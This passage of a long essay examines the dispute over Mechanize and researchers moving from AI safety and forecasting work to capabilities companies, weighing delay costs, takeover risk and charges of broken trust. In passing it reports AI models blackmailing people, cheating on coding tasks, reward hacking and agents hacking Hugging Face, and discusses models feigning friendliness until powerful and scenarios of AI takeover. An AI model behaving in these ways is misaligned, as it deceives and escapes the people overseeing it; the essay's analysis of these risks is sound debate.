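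Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the founders ignore humanity's growing ability to act together. Kulveit grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but argues that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. A determinist could reply that states have so far managed to refuse mainly things of limited value, such as human cloning, and that AI is worth far more. This is a serious reply, but it supports only a prediction that coordination will probably fail, which is a much weaker claim than that the future is already determined.

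In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist agrees with the founders that how a society produces things largely shapes the rest of its life. But the founders also claim that a highly automated world will be very good, and the critic finds that they give this claim a paragraph and a half and no evidence. The second claim matters more, because if such a world is certain to come, people would like to know what it will be like before they speed up its arrival.

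The founders also concede that resistance can delay the outcome, but they seem not to notice that this means the date is not fixed. Most of their opponents are asking for a later date, so even someone who accepts the founders' determinism still has to be persuaded that sooner is better.

### What delay costs the living

The argument for faster AI is that delay hurts people who would have benefited from it sooner. Dyos quotes the founders as expecting automation to bring goods and services "that we can't even imagine today", so they naturally think every year without it is a great loss. Sevilla, who on the whole supports faster development, has said that he selfishly cares about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that whether explosive growth comes in 10 years or 20 might make a big difference to some of his older relatives.

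An argument against AI must be flawed if it includes the people AI might kill but leaves out the people it might save. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 30 million deaths that it could have prevented.

But by the same calculation, making AI safer also saves many lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of risk that AI kills everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, even counting only people already alive. If the extra time that Amodei wants for alignment came to two years and cut the risk from 15 per cent to 10 per cent, it would save 410 million expected lives and lose 60 million.

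In a more extreme example, Sevilla said he would refuse a 100-year delay even if it cut the risk from 15 per cent to 1 per cent. Judged by the interests of people alive today, this is easier to defend than it sounds, because nearly all of them would be dead before the AI arrived.

Take someone with 40 years left to live. If the world accepts the delay, that person gets 40 years and none of the benefits. If it refuses, the person has a 15 per cent chance of dying soon and an 85 per cent chance of living 40 years plus whatever AI adds. The two choices are equal when:

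0.85 × (40 + extra years) = 40

If AI would add more than about 7 years to the average life, this person should agree with Sevilla. Someone with only 10 years left needs less than two extra years to benefit overall, which fits his concern for older relatives. A child with 70 years left needs more than 12. This calculation values every year equally, whenever it comes, and assumes that any disaster happens immediately.

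Sevilla's choice looks much worse if we count future generations. At about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years. Raising their chance of ever being born from 85 to 99 per cent is worth far more than 7 years each for those alive now. Someone can reasonably give extra weight to living people, as most of us do with our own families. But giving the unborn no weight is harder to justify, and Sevilla called his own reasons selfish.

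A hundred-year delay is also unusually easy to reject, and hardly anyone in the argument over Anthropic and Mechanize is asking for one. A person could agree with Sevilla in rejecting it and still think that Mechanize should have waited two years.

### Whether the case for AI takeover can be tested

All these calculations depend on how large the risk is, and the founders think critics have no good evidence that it is large. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that the founders considered the closest thing to a standard statement of the case that the risk is large. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods will give AI strange goals that nobody intended, and that once such an AI is more powerful than humanity, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing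 those goals.

The founders' main complaint is that nothing seems to count against this theory. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. The founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague has poisoned the homemade cookies they brought to the office. They say this is possible, since someone could have many motives for sharing food, but it would be silly to take the idea seriously without a particular reason for suspicion.

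They also reject the comparison with evolution, on which the book relies heavily. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would come to love ice cream. The founders reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every weight in the model directly. They think raising a child is a closer comparison, since people who grow up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

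The book's other claim is that humanity gets only one try, because nobody can correct a mistake in a machine that is already powerful enough to defeat us. The founders expect AI to pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable. They place Microsoft, as a company, in the middle of that range, since no one could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. They expect developers to see and fix problems at these stages, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

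Much of this is persuasive against the book's confidence, because a theory that fits whatever happens should not make anyone nearly certain that humanity will die. But the founders' own theory has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler, and the founders reply that these are human vices and therefore evidence of human-like motives. Since people have done nearly every bad thing an AI could do, it is hard to imagine what a model could do that would show this theory to be false.

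Even human-like motives aren't very comforting. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too, because they would want things other people don't. Another argued that some dangers follow logically from how training works and might appear only in very capable systems. On this view, a weak model's good behaviour is poor evidence of safety, because it would gain nothing from deceiving anyone. The founders could fairly ask how anyone would test such a claim in time, but the difficulty of testing for a danger doesn't make it smaller.

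Mechanize's work is also evidence against the idea that developers get what they train for. A model learns whatever earns the reward, which is sometimes a cheat like the special rule for SPRING10. In the founders' defence, people can see and fix a bad grader. The founders list this kind of cheating, usually called reward hacking, among the most plausible future risks, but they don't think it leads to extinction.

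The incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. It was the kind of intermediate-stage warning the founders had predicted, and it did not end in catastrophe. But it also makes their description of models as well behaved seem out of date, less than a year after they published it. Warnings also help only if developers have time to learn from each one before they build the next model. Cars and planes became safer over many decades. Relying on trial and error to make AI safe is a good reason to want slower development, so it is odd that the founders rely on it while trying to speed AI up.

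Their essay also leaves out moderate views of the risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 5 per cent can agree with nearly everything the founders say about Yudkowsky and still think Mechanize was a bad idea.

### Who would have power when nobody needs workers

Even if AI never acts against people, full automation would leave most of them with nothing to sell. Dyos quotes Besiroglu's answer that wages could rise, because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". Wages can rise this way while AI does only part of the work, as they did with many earlier machines. But this answer fails for a company that aims to automate every job, because no such roles would remain once it succeeded.

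Besiroglu's other answer, which is better, is that people also live on rents, dividends and government welfare, so they could become richer even as their wages fell. An economy that grew explosively could certainly afford to support everyone, but whether it did would depend on which countries had the money. The world's $60 trillion in wages comes to about $7,300 a year for each person alive, while the American share comes to about $53,000 for each American. If the profits from automation go mostly to companies in a few rich countries, those governments can tax them and pay their own citizens, but a government in Kenya or Bangladesh would have very little to tax.

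People without work might also lose the power to demand payment. Employers and governments treat workers tolerably well partly because they need them. Workers can strike, and a state funded by income tax needs its taxpayers to be productive and reasonably content. Drago and Rudolf Laine call the loss of this protection the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, in which rulers who can live on oil money neglect their people. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that run much of the economy. Trading with people is usually better than robbing them, because people who are robbed stop producing, but this doesn't protect someone who owns land and produces nothing.

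The founders could reply that pensioners already do no paid work and live fairly well, because they vote and the law protects their property. They could also point to Norway, which became rich on oil without neglecting its citizens. Both are good examples of what strong institutions can do, but pensioners have working relatives, and Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil. No country has yet kept its institutions healthy after nearly everyone's labour became worthless.

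Sevilla takes this danger more seriously than a violent takeover. He has said he worries about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control over the economy and the state without any machine attacking them. He still wants AI to come faster. These views are compatible if he thinks governments will adapt in time, but faster AI gives them fewer years to work out how people without jobs will keep a say in government.

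## The view that these companies do harm and break trust

Many critics of Mechanize thought its founders were morally at fault, not just mistaken about AI. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and used to organise effective altruists at Harvard, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X. Effective Altruism Forum users argued about the company at length in April 2025, and Barnett defended himself there.

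The critics tended to treat three charges as one: that Mechanize makes a catastrophe more likely, that its founders used money, data or a reputation that other people gave them for safety work, and that they went ahead against the judgement of well-informed peers. Any of these could be true without the others. If three bank engineers had founded Mechanize, it would have been just as dangerous, but nobody would have called them traitors. If someone at Epoch AI had secretly given its private data to a campaign to slow AI down, that would have been a betrayal even if the campaign did a lot of good.

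One forum commenter suspected that critics who spoke of betrayal mostly meant that the founders were on the wrong side. This was probably true of some of them, but the complaint about trust deserves a separate answer.

### Whether Mechanize makes a catastrophe more likely

Mowshowitz collected many of the first reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, admired the founders' earlier work but thought automating most human labour would be a huge loss for most people. He also thought it would contribute directly to runaway growth in machine intelligence, and called the two "inextricably linked".

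The best argument for this link concerns autonomy, the ability to do long jobs without supervision. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, expected autonomy to be the slowest part of AGI to arrive, and Mechanize was working directly on it. If a lack of autonomy is what limits AI, training tasks that teach it do more to bring dangerous systems closer than further improvement in mathematics would. Kulveit added that such skills make raw intelligence more useful, which gives companies another reason to race to build smarter models.

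Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, defended Mechanize at first because he preferred specialised AI to general superintelligence. Ngo replied that Mechanize's product was one of the least specialised he had ever heard an AI company pitch. Ngo was right, since Mechanize had promised in its announcement to cover everything people do at work.

Leong, a frequent writer on the forum, thought the company's decision to start with software engineering was even harder to defend. Barnett answered that a "software singularity", in which AI rapidly improves itself by writing better software, was unlikely. He saw programming mainly as a large and growing share of office wages. He added that even if he thought one was coming, he would still expect speeding up AI to be good. Leong compared this to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller".

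Much of this disagreement is about when superintelligence will arrive. According to Mowshowitz, the founders did not expect it until about 2045. If they were right, the world could have decades of useful automation first, and speeding that up might make sense. If superintelligence is close, the same work leaves people less time to prepare for it. Most people at the major labs already expected it sooner, so relying on the founders' estimate was risky.

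Barnett and his critics also disagree about what would count as a catastrophe. In an April 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett wrote that AI systems with goals of their own would probably be conscious and matter morally about as much as people. He was "pretty happy" to give them legal rights and some control of the future, much as people hand the world on to children who don't share all their values. Many of his critics see losing control of the future to such systems as the disaster they are trying to prevent. No test of a model's behaviour would settle this disagreement. Barnett does limit the risk he would accept, saying he probably wouldn't cure ageing if it raised the risk of human extinction by 40 percentage points.

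Some people on the forum thought the alarm was silly because ambitious AI start-ups appear all the time and usually fail. That was a fair guess in April 2025, but it became much less convincing when Google wanted to pay more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize's help.

The charge of harm is plausible to anyone who thinks AI poses more than a tiny risk. But it applies equally to every other company that sells good RL environments to frontier labs. Unlike most of their competitors, Mechanize's founders had heard the case against their work many times and rejected it.

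### Whether the founders misused what others gave them

A commenter on the forum used an invented example to make the strongest case for the charge of broken trust. A young lawyer wins a sought-after job at an environmental charity called Treehuggers, which spends several years training them. The lawyer then uses the skills and reputation gained there to get a well-paid job at Big Timber. Most people would think badly of this lawyer even if no contract forbade the move. How closely Mechanize resembles the example depends partly on what its founders took with them.

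Mechanize's founders do not seem to have diverted grant money to the company. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for much of Epoch AI's work, so it indirectly paid part of their salaries there. Barnett replied that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and that he had never redirected a grant meant for slowing AI down. As far as he knew, the grant that supported him had not mentioned slowing AI down.

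In a later exchange on LessWrong, a commenter accused the founders of "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea". When another user asked for a source, the commenter cited only Besiroglu and Erdil's past work at Epoch AI and a half-remembered tweet. The commenter then agreed it was wrong to suggest that Open Philanthropy had knowingly funded Mechanize, and promised to edit the post.

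The same commenter still thought it very likely that some early work on the start-up was done on salaries funded by Open Philanthropy. This is possible, since people often think about their next job while doing their current one. But the only evidence the commenter found was research on the economic effects of automation, including an essay arguing that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work. Epoch AI published that essay in its newsletter, where any competitor could read it.

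The evidence about data is thin too. Barnett wrote that Mechanize did not plan on "meaningfully making use of" benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. A critic pointed out that "meaningfully" left him a lot of leeway. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wondered whether Mechanize would have had to pay Epoch AI for its benchmarks, and someone else read a post on X as implying that Mechanize had bought some of Epoch AI's intellectual property. If it did, Barnett's denial would look less complete, but Epoch AI would at least have been paid. Nobody produced evidence of a sale or of misuse. Barnett was annoyed, reasonably, that some people still treated the accusation as credible after he had denied it.

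The founders took knowledge, skill and a reputation with them. Epoch AI had given them years to study what AI could and couldn't do, and people in the safety community had talked to them freely. Leong called the launch "a massive burning of the commons". On this view, everyone benefits when forecasters with different opinions can work together and outsiders can tell them things without worrying about how they will use the information. If a few of those forecasters use what they learn to speed up AI, people become more guarded and funders more suspicious, which harms everyone else in the field.

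If this argument is sound, there should be some visible damage. Leong expected Epoch AI to find it harder to raise money, but the opposite happened. Epoch AI (2026) reported raising over $10 million and publishing more than 100 pieces of work in 2025, the year of the dispute. Coefficient Giving has granted it more money since the launch than in the nearly three years before. People may well have become more careful about what they tell forecasters in private, but that would be much harder to detect.

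A rule against using knowledge from a job in ways the former employer dislikes would also forbid too much. Several people have left OpenAI because they thought it was reckless, and have used what they learned there to criticise it or to work on safety elsewhere. Most of Mechanize's critics would applaud them. A narrower rule against using secrets or taking private data is easy to defend, but nobody has shown that Mechanize's founders did either.

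### Whether Epoch AI was a safety organisation

The comparison with Treehuggers works only if Epoch AI had a cause it could betray. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* told donors that it wanted "to enable better governance" as AI changed the economy, partly by studying "which levers can be used to influence AI progress". Epoch AI made the same appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even Dyos, writing for Fortune, described Epoch AI as "an artificial intelligence governance institution".

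Epoch's early habits also looked like those of a safety group. In a discussion under *Announcing Epoch*, the post that launched the organisation, a team member said that staff announced plans to publish so that colleagues could object. The team member recalled at least three occasions when they had dropped a project or cut information from an article for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic. An organisation that simply wanted faster AI would have had little reason to do this.

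As late as January 2025, Sevilla wrote that he took AI risks seriously and thought them worth preparing for. After the launch, Habryka quoted this as evidence that Epoch AI had presented itself as caring about safety. But Sevilla favours faster AI, and he can do so while taking its risks seriously.

People who knew the founders were less surprised by the launch. Tao Lin, who had talked with all three over several years, said they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed strongly in favour of it. "I don't feel betrayed," Lin wrote, "we were allies in one context, but no longer." Besiroglu disputed that he and his co-founders had belonged to the safety community. Ngo accepted this as a partial correction, but thought the founders had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to stand.

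Barnett has the best defence of the three because he had stated his doubts openly. In February 2024 he asked on the forum why effective altruists hadn't explored the case for speeding AI up. That April he posted a list of his disagreements with them. He doubted that a weak AI would pretend to be friendly until it was strong enough to take over, expected alignment to be fairly easy, and thought governments were more likely to regulate AI too much than too little. He concluded that accelerating AI was probably better than delaying it. The post appeared a year before Mechanize was founded, and even some readers who disagreed liked it.

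Another commenter looked up the insults in the Oxford English Dictionary, which describes a sell-out as someone who betrays their principles for expedience. The commenter argued that the word didn't fit Barnett because he had acted on his principles, and that "traitor" fit poorly because he had spent years publicly arguing against the cause he was accused of betraying.

Besiroglu had been associate director since Epoch AI launched, so he had more responsibility than an ordinary employee for what donors believed about it. He had also answered publicly for the secrecy over FrontierMath. None of this shows that he misled anyone about his own opinions. But a senior manager who raises money from people with a particular worry should make sure they know if he doesn't share it, and Besiroglu seems to have done less of this than Barnett.

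### Whether donors should have got their money back

In early 2023, Epoch AI appealed for $2.64 million for the year beginning that October and $3.42 million for the year after. A commenter on the forum argued that donors might have had good reason to give, but that the organisation's views might then have changed before it spent the money. If donors would not have supported the organisation with its new views, the commenter suggested, perhaps it should have offered to return the remaining money or pass it on to another charity.

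The commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group that moves towards the centre, and said such a group generally shouldn't spend progressives' donations on promoting its new opinions. But the commenter thought Epoch AI's change was much smaller, and that donors had arguably got the forecasts and data they paid for.

A fair refund would be hard to calculate. Suppose donors gave exactly what Epoch AI asked for, and it spent each year's money evenly. If its views changed when Mechanize launched in mid-April 2025, the refund would cover the remaining five and a half months of the budget, or about $1.6 million. But Sevilla had already called slowing AI down a mistake in January, and a refund counted from the start of that month would be nearly $2.6 million. The staff also disagreed with one another, so Epoch AI had no single set of views whose change could be dated. Sevilla said that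 he had tried to be open about his growing scepticism, but that he changed his mind often and telling people about every change took a lot of time.

Whether trust was broken also depends on what donors wanted. On Manifund, a website where people discuss and fund charitable projects, one donor worried that Epoch AI's work would make companies race harder by showing them when they were behind (the comment is on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*). The donor thought the same information could also help whoever was ahead realise it, and cited the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union had more missiles. The donor gave a token amount and encouraged others to give. Someone who had considered the danger and funded the research anyway could hardly complain that AI companies found it useful.

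Most charities change over time, and donors normally accept that managers will use their own judgement. Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, should repay donors because it now concentrates on AI, and few people would say it should. Donors have a strong claim only if a charity breaks a specific promise, and no one has shown that Epoch AI broke one. Epoch AI could still have told donors earlier and more plainly how sceptical some of its leaders had become.

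### Whether the founders should have deferred to their peers

Most people in the safety community who spoke up about Mechanize thought it was a bad idea. There is a good argument for taking this kind of opposition seriously. Suppose 20 well-informed people could each start a harmful project, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them starts it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

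Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The person who acts tends to be the one who has made the biggest mistake, so anyone whose informed peers nearly all disagree with them should suspect that the mistake is theirs. The agreement among Mechanize's three founders is weak evidence that they were right, since they had worked together for years and started the company because they agreed.

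But giving everyone a veto would be just as bad. If a project is good, and each of the 20 people has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to it, somebody will block it about 64 per cent of the time. It is also unclear whose opinion should count. People mostly join the safety community because they are already worried about AI, so they are probably more likely than others to object to Mechanize. Mechanize's backers included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. Both knew a great deal about AI, but they also worked for companies that might want to buy what Mechanize sold.

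Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that one of Leong's attacks on the founders' motives was a strawman, but he made a better argument against Mechanize. He was sympathetic to the idea that even someone with the founders' general views could probably do more good elsewhere, and should give some weight to cooperating with others. Someone who believes AI is mostly beneficial could, for instance, build better medical software without alarming their former colleagues.

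The founders therefore had a duty to listen and explain themselves, but not to obey. By this standard they did fairly well. After the launch, a worried forum user asked them to defend the company in detail and take part in a public debate. Someone else pointed out that few people had argued about AI risk on the forum as much as Barnett.

Sevilla faced a related complaint because he had said he cared especially about his own family benefiting from AI. One commenter compared working in AI to holding public office, since both can impose serious risks on people who haven't agreed to them. The commenter argued that a politician shouldn't give extra weight to how a law would affect their mother, and that perhaps the director of Epoch AI shouldn't either. Another commenter answered that nobody objects when politicians say they want a better world for their children, because they can usually achieve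 this only by helping everyone else's children too.

This reply is only partly convincing. Sevilla's older relatives would gain only what other old people would, but old people as a group have more reason to gamble on fast progress than children do. Someone who favours their parents may therefore favour a whole generation without meaning to. Sevilla was at least honest about his concern for his relatives, and many people who want to slow AI down are surely thinking about their own families too.

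### What might have prevented the dispute

Leong's first suggestion was that forecasting and evaluation organisations should hire more carefully. This might have kept Barnett out of Epoch AI if he already held the views he later published, but it could not have excluded Besiroglu, who co-founded the organisation, or stopped Sevilla from changing his mind.

Yarrow Bouchard, another forum user, objected that hiring only people who think AGI is near and dangerous would also make an organisation's forecasts worse, because they would just reflect what it believed when it hired them. David Mathers replied that an organisation could still hire people who disagree about when AGI will arrive, as long as they don't want to speed AI up. Mathers thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction, but that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was very bad.

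This would preserve some disagreement, but opinions about speed are closely connected to opinions about risk, which forecasters are supposed to investigate. An Epoch AI employee warned that Leong's approach was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". Applicants would also soon learn which answers to give. Barnett would have been easy to reject because he had written down his views, but someone who kept quiet would have got the job.

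Another commenter wanted Epoch AI to be more selective about projects instead of people. For example, it could have avoided testing how well AI uses a computer, because labs badly want to improve that skill. This would have slowed the founders' education a little, but it would also have left the public knowing less about an ability that matters for both jobs and safety.

Funders could attach conditions to their grants, most directly a waiting period like those some governments impose on departing officials. If Besiroglu and Erdil had agreed to wait a year before joining or founding a capabilities company, Mechanize would probably have opened in the spring of 2026, unless Barnett had started without them. That would have been a real delay in a fast-moving business. But good researchers would demand more pay or go elsewhere, and California, where many AI companies have their offices, does not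 enforce most noncompete agreements. The condition might also keep researchers from taking safety jobs at frontier labs unless it were carefully drafted.

Shorter grants would deal with the refund problem, because a funder could decline to renew. But staff would have less security, and a small number of funders would gain even more power over what researchers dare to say. Open Philanthropy tried a much stronger form of control when it took a seat on OpenAI's board, and it is hard to say what that achieved.

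Rules on intellectual property would be less burdensome. An organisation could forbid departing staff to take unpublished test questions, private datasets or anything that outsiders told them in confidence, as many ordinary companies already do. Such rules would probably have changed little in Mechanize's case, given Barnett's denial, but they would have let Epoch AI state clearly what the founders could use. Departing staff would still know how to build a good test, and it would be wrong to try to stop them from using that knowledge.

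The best remedy is probably for organisations to tell donors when their leaders' views change. Once a year, and whenever it asks for money, an organisation like Epoch AI could publish a page on what its leaders think about AI risk, how much the staff disagree and which companies pay it. This would have given donors a chance to give elsewhere, and fewer people would have felt deceived, though it would not have stopped Mechanize. The page would take a few days' work. The main danger is that staff might feel pressure to agree with it, so it should include disagreements.

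Epoch AI has partly done this through Sevilla's *What is Epoch?* and a public list of donors and clients, although it may leave out paid work worth less than $30,000. There is no public sign that it has adopted a values test for new staff or a waiting period for those who leave, or that Coefficient Giving has made either a condition of its grants. Coefficient Giving had the most reason of any funder to feel betrayed, but its continued support suggests that it still thought Epoch AI's work was worth funding.

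## Why researchers make the move

Some critics of Mechanize thought its founders had sold out, while the founders said they were acting on their beliefs. Either account could be true of some founders and not others. Besides a motive, a founder has to think the work is acceptable, know how to do it and find someone to pay for it, and these may have different causes. For example, the prospect of money might explain why someone started a company in 2025 but not why they thought faster AI was good.

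Nobody can observe motives directly, but the rival explanations make different predictions about what founders said and when they said it.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| They believed early that AI would be powerful | The same people were both afraid and ambitious, before there was much money in AI |
| Their skills were valuable to AI companies | The new work resembles the old, whatever the person thinks of the risk |
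| They changed their minds about the risk | They voiced doubts before they moved |
| Money and investors attracted them | Moves follow the market |
| They came to believe what suited them | Their opinions shift with their jobs, and shift back when they leave |
| The nonprofit field gave founders too little support | They looked for nonprofit backing first and could not get enough |

### Believing in powerful AI before others did

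Anyone who thinks a machine could one day do everything people do has reason both to fear it and to want to build it. DeepMind is the best example, because its co-founder Shane Legg already thought AI was the greatest risk of the century when a company trying to build such a machine could hardly raise money.

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that the people who fear AI will destroy humanity have so far only sped up its development. Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised Mechanize, has written that for a long time he half accepted that AI safety "might have messed up big-time" by leading people to found the AGI labs, but did nothing differently. He took the idea seriously only after watching the drama at OpenAI first-hand. He also complains that the safety community convinced several of the most influential AI researchers of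 the danger without getting them to think clearly about it. He gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, whose strategy he finds hard to make sense of.

Persuading people that AI will be powerful doesn't determine what they will do about it. Someone who helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 gave an example in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS. The commenter said their most obvious effect on anybody was on a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided during their conversations to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI.

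A participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that people worried about AI could advance it even if they never start a company. The participant argued that most machine-learning researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become respectable, so they are unlikely to have very original ideas about it. A few people try to work out for themselves what advanced AI will be like. This produces a conceptual plan of what comes next, and many of them then work on that plan. For example, a researcher who fears self-improving AI might write down which abilities it would need, in what order they might arrive and how to test for each. An engineer at a frontier lab could use the same document as a list of things to build.

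The participant's main example was Anthropic, whose staff took recursive self-improvement and superintelligence much more seriously than most people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The participant thought this helped Anthropic catch up from far behind. It may have, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3. The other person in the exchange thought the effect occurred mainly when few researchers outside the safety community believed in AGI, so anyone trying to build it had to hire from a small group. Now that many people at the labs believe in AGI, the belief should explain fewer new moves.

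Ambition and fear explain Mechanize only in part. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the computing power behind AI grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, at least a billionfold, in about a decade. That growth brought a few big new abilities, which they list as playing complex games, using language, and then reasoning, coding and perhaps mathematics. If several more such steps remain, AI that can do everything is a long way off. The founders plainly expected AI to transform the economy, so they had the ambition but little of the fear.

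Ngo has proposed a more general theory, "perverse pessimization", that organisations devoted to a cause, especially activist groups, often end up producing the opposite of what they intended. The reply *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that ordinary mistakes explain most of his cases, and that it is more useful to look at those mistakes directly. The reply is right when the question is why particular people started particular companies, because even if Ngo has found a real pattern, it does not show whether Besiroglu was moved by an argument, an opportunity or an investor.

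### Skills that AI companies will pay for

Safety researchers often have the skills AI companies need. Ngo now doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research, and asks how people could use such a line "to figure out who to ostracize". If the two are that similar, a researcher can move from one to the other without learning many new skills.

The researchers' careers fit this explanation well. Mechanize's founders moved from benchmarks to RL environments, the head of Calaveras moved from evaluations to training data, and Anthropic's founders kept training large language models.

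But skill is a much better guide to who can make the move than to who will, because people with the same skills also reach the opposite conclusion. *Measuring is not enough anymore* is by someone who worked on several tests of general AI capabilities and built one of the tasks METR uses to test AI agents. The writer now thinks this kind of measurement helps cause the progress it records, because companies see the trend and invest enough to keep up with it, and that on the whole it makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone like this could presumably sell tasks to a frontier lab but has good reason not to want to.

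Some researchers may make the move without ever quite deciding to. For example, a start-up might sell a test for whether a coding model lies about having finished a job. A lab buys the test and asks for a version it can train on, which seems fine, since the lab wants a more honest model. The lab then asks for 500 more coding exercises, most of which have nothing to do with honesty, and the start-up agrees because it has salaries to pay.

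*There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a post from the consultancy AE Studio, urges people who care about safety to found companies, but admits that some alignment organisations get "frog-boiled" into capabilities organisations. AE Studio thinks the harm is negligible because so many more people already work on capabilities. It also cites its own survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 per cent of whom disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might advance capabilities.

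That is a sensible opinion, since a rule against any such work would forbid a lot of useful research. But it means that a founder who drifts has no obvious point at which to stop. Drift cannot explain Mechanize, which announced on its first day that it wanted to automate the whole economy. Drift better explains small companies whose founders meant to work on safety, and outsiders would find it hard to detect.

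### Changing one's mind about the risk

Barnett's posts are the best evidence that a founder sincerely doubted the danger. He published his list of disagreements with other effective altruists a year before Mechanize was founded, and someone who defended him during the dispute said Barnett had been arguing publicly against slowing AI down for at least two and a half years. If so, he had doubts by about the time ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone could have expected to get rich by selling RL environments.

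Barnett also gave reasons that other people could test, which he probably wouldn't have done if he only wanted an excuse. For instance, he argued that checking work is usually easier than doing it, so people should be able to supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, use it to supervise a smarter one, and so on. A critic replied that researchers had tried such a chain, with weaker models supervising stronger ones, and found that it didn't help at all with the reward models used for ChatGPT.

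Some of his other reasons were moral and did not depend on evidence about AI. He thought morality "can be anything we want it to be" and chose to give substantial weight to people alive now, including those he knew and loved. A researcher with this outlook could agree with most of the safety community about how large the risk is and still want AI sooner.

This shows that Barnett's doubts came before the company, but not that he changed his mind, and he may never have needed to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work in safety and forecasting, and 50 of them have always thought faster AI would be good. If five of the 50 and two of the other 950 move to capabilities companies, an outside observer might count seven converts, even though five of them had always held that view.

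A change of mind about the risk is not enough to explain the move, though it may remove an obstacle for someone who already has the skills and an opportunity. Jaime Sevilla became more sceptical of the risks but stayed at Epoch AI instead of leaving to build powerful AI. Dario Amodei was a sceptic in 2011, but he became more worried and founded a lab to deal with the danger, which itself builds powerful AI.

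### Money and convenient beliefs

Money explains the timing of Mechanize better than it explains the founders' opinions. Barnett seems to have held much the same views on AI risk in April 2024 as in April 2025. In between, labs had begun to want far more training tasks, so someone who had believed for years that faster AI was good could now start a company based on that belief.

Money doesn't explain the founding of DeepMind well and only partly explains Anthropic's, since both started before anyone knew how profitable AI would be. Some people also leave even though staying would earn them money. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up unvested equity to leave Anthropic.

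Status may attract people as strongly as money. A commenter on Kidd's post guessed that Elon Musk turned to capabilities work partly because capabilities founders were getting more status than safety founders. This is only a guess about one man, but it fits Musk's bitterness about losing DeepMind at least as well as a purely financial motive.

People can also come to believe what their job requires. In a comment on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a forum user called Linch recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google. After leaving, Linch slowly became more cynical again, returning to roughly the 2018 level. Linch mentioned this while asking Ngo to disclose a conflict of interest, and Ngo agreed. The timing suggests that the job influenced Linch's opinion, although this is one person's memory and concerns a much less serious subject.

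Nothing similar is known about Barnett, and his early posts are strong evidence that he didn't make up his opinions to justify the company. They are weaker evidence against a more gradual bias, and couldn't rule it out however early he wrote them. Epoch AI's staff spent years studying how valuable automation would be, and a researcher who does that may grow attached to the conclusion long before anyone offers money.

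Convenient belief is a more worrying explanation at Anthropic. Samin, a critic of the company, writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of people work on capabilities there because they think having Anthropic at the frontier is good for the world, although they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are wrong. If Samin's description is accurate, these employees have kept their views about AI but decided that their employer is an exception, a belief that is convenient for both them and the company.

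Many of these researchers' peers may also be making the same move. Ngo thinks Anthropic has in effect become the cultural and financial centre of effective altruism, and that the rest of the movement may end up mainly as its recruiting pipeline. A young researcher whose friends and mentors all admire the company would be unlikely to feel that joining it meant changing sides.

Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic closely fits Samin's description, since he continued the same sort of research at a company he expected to be safer. But he resigned when he decided he had been wrong, despite the considerable sacrifice, so his belief was evidently more than an excuse. The people who stayed may be equally sincere, but their staying does not show this, because their interests as well as their beliefs gave them reason to stay.

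### Whether the safety field drives founders away

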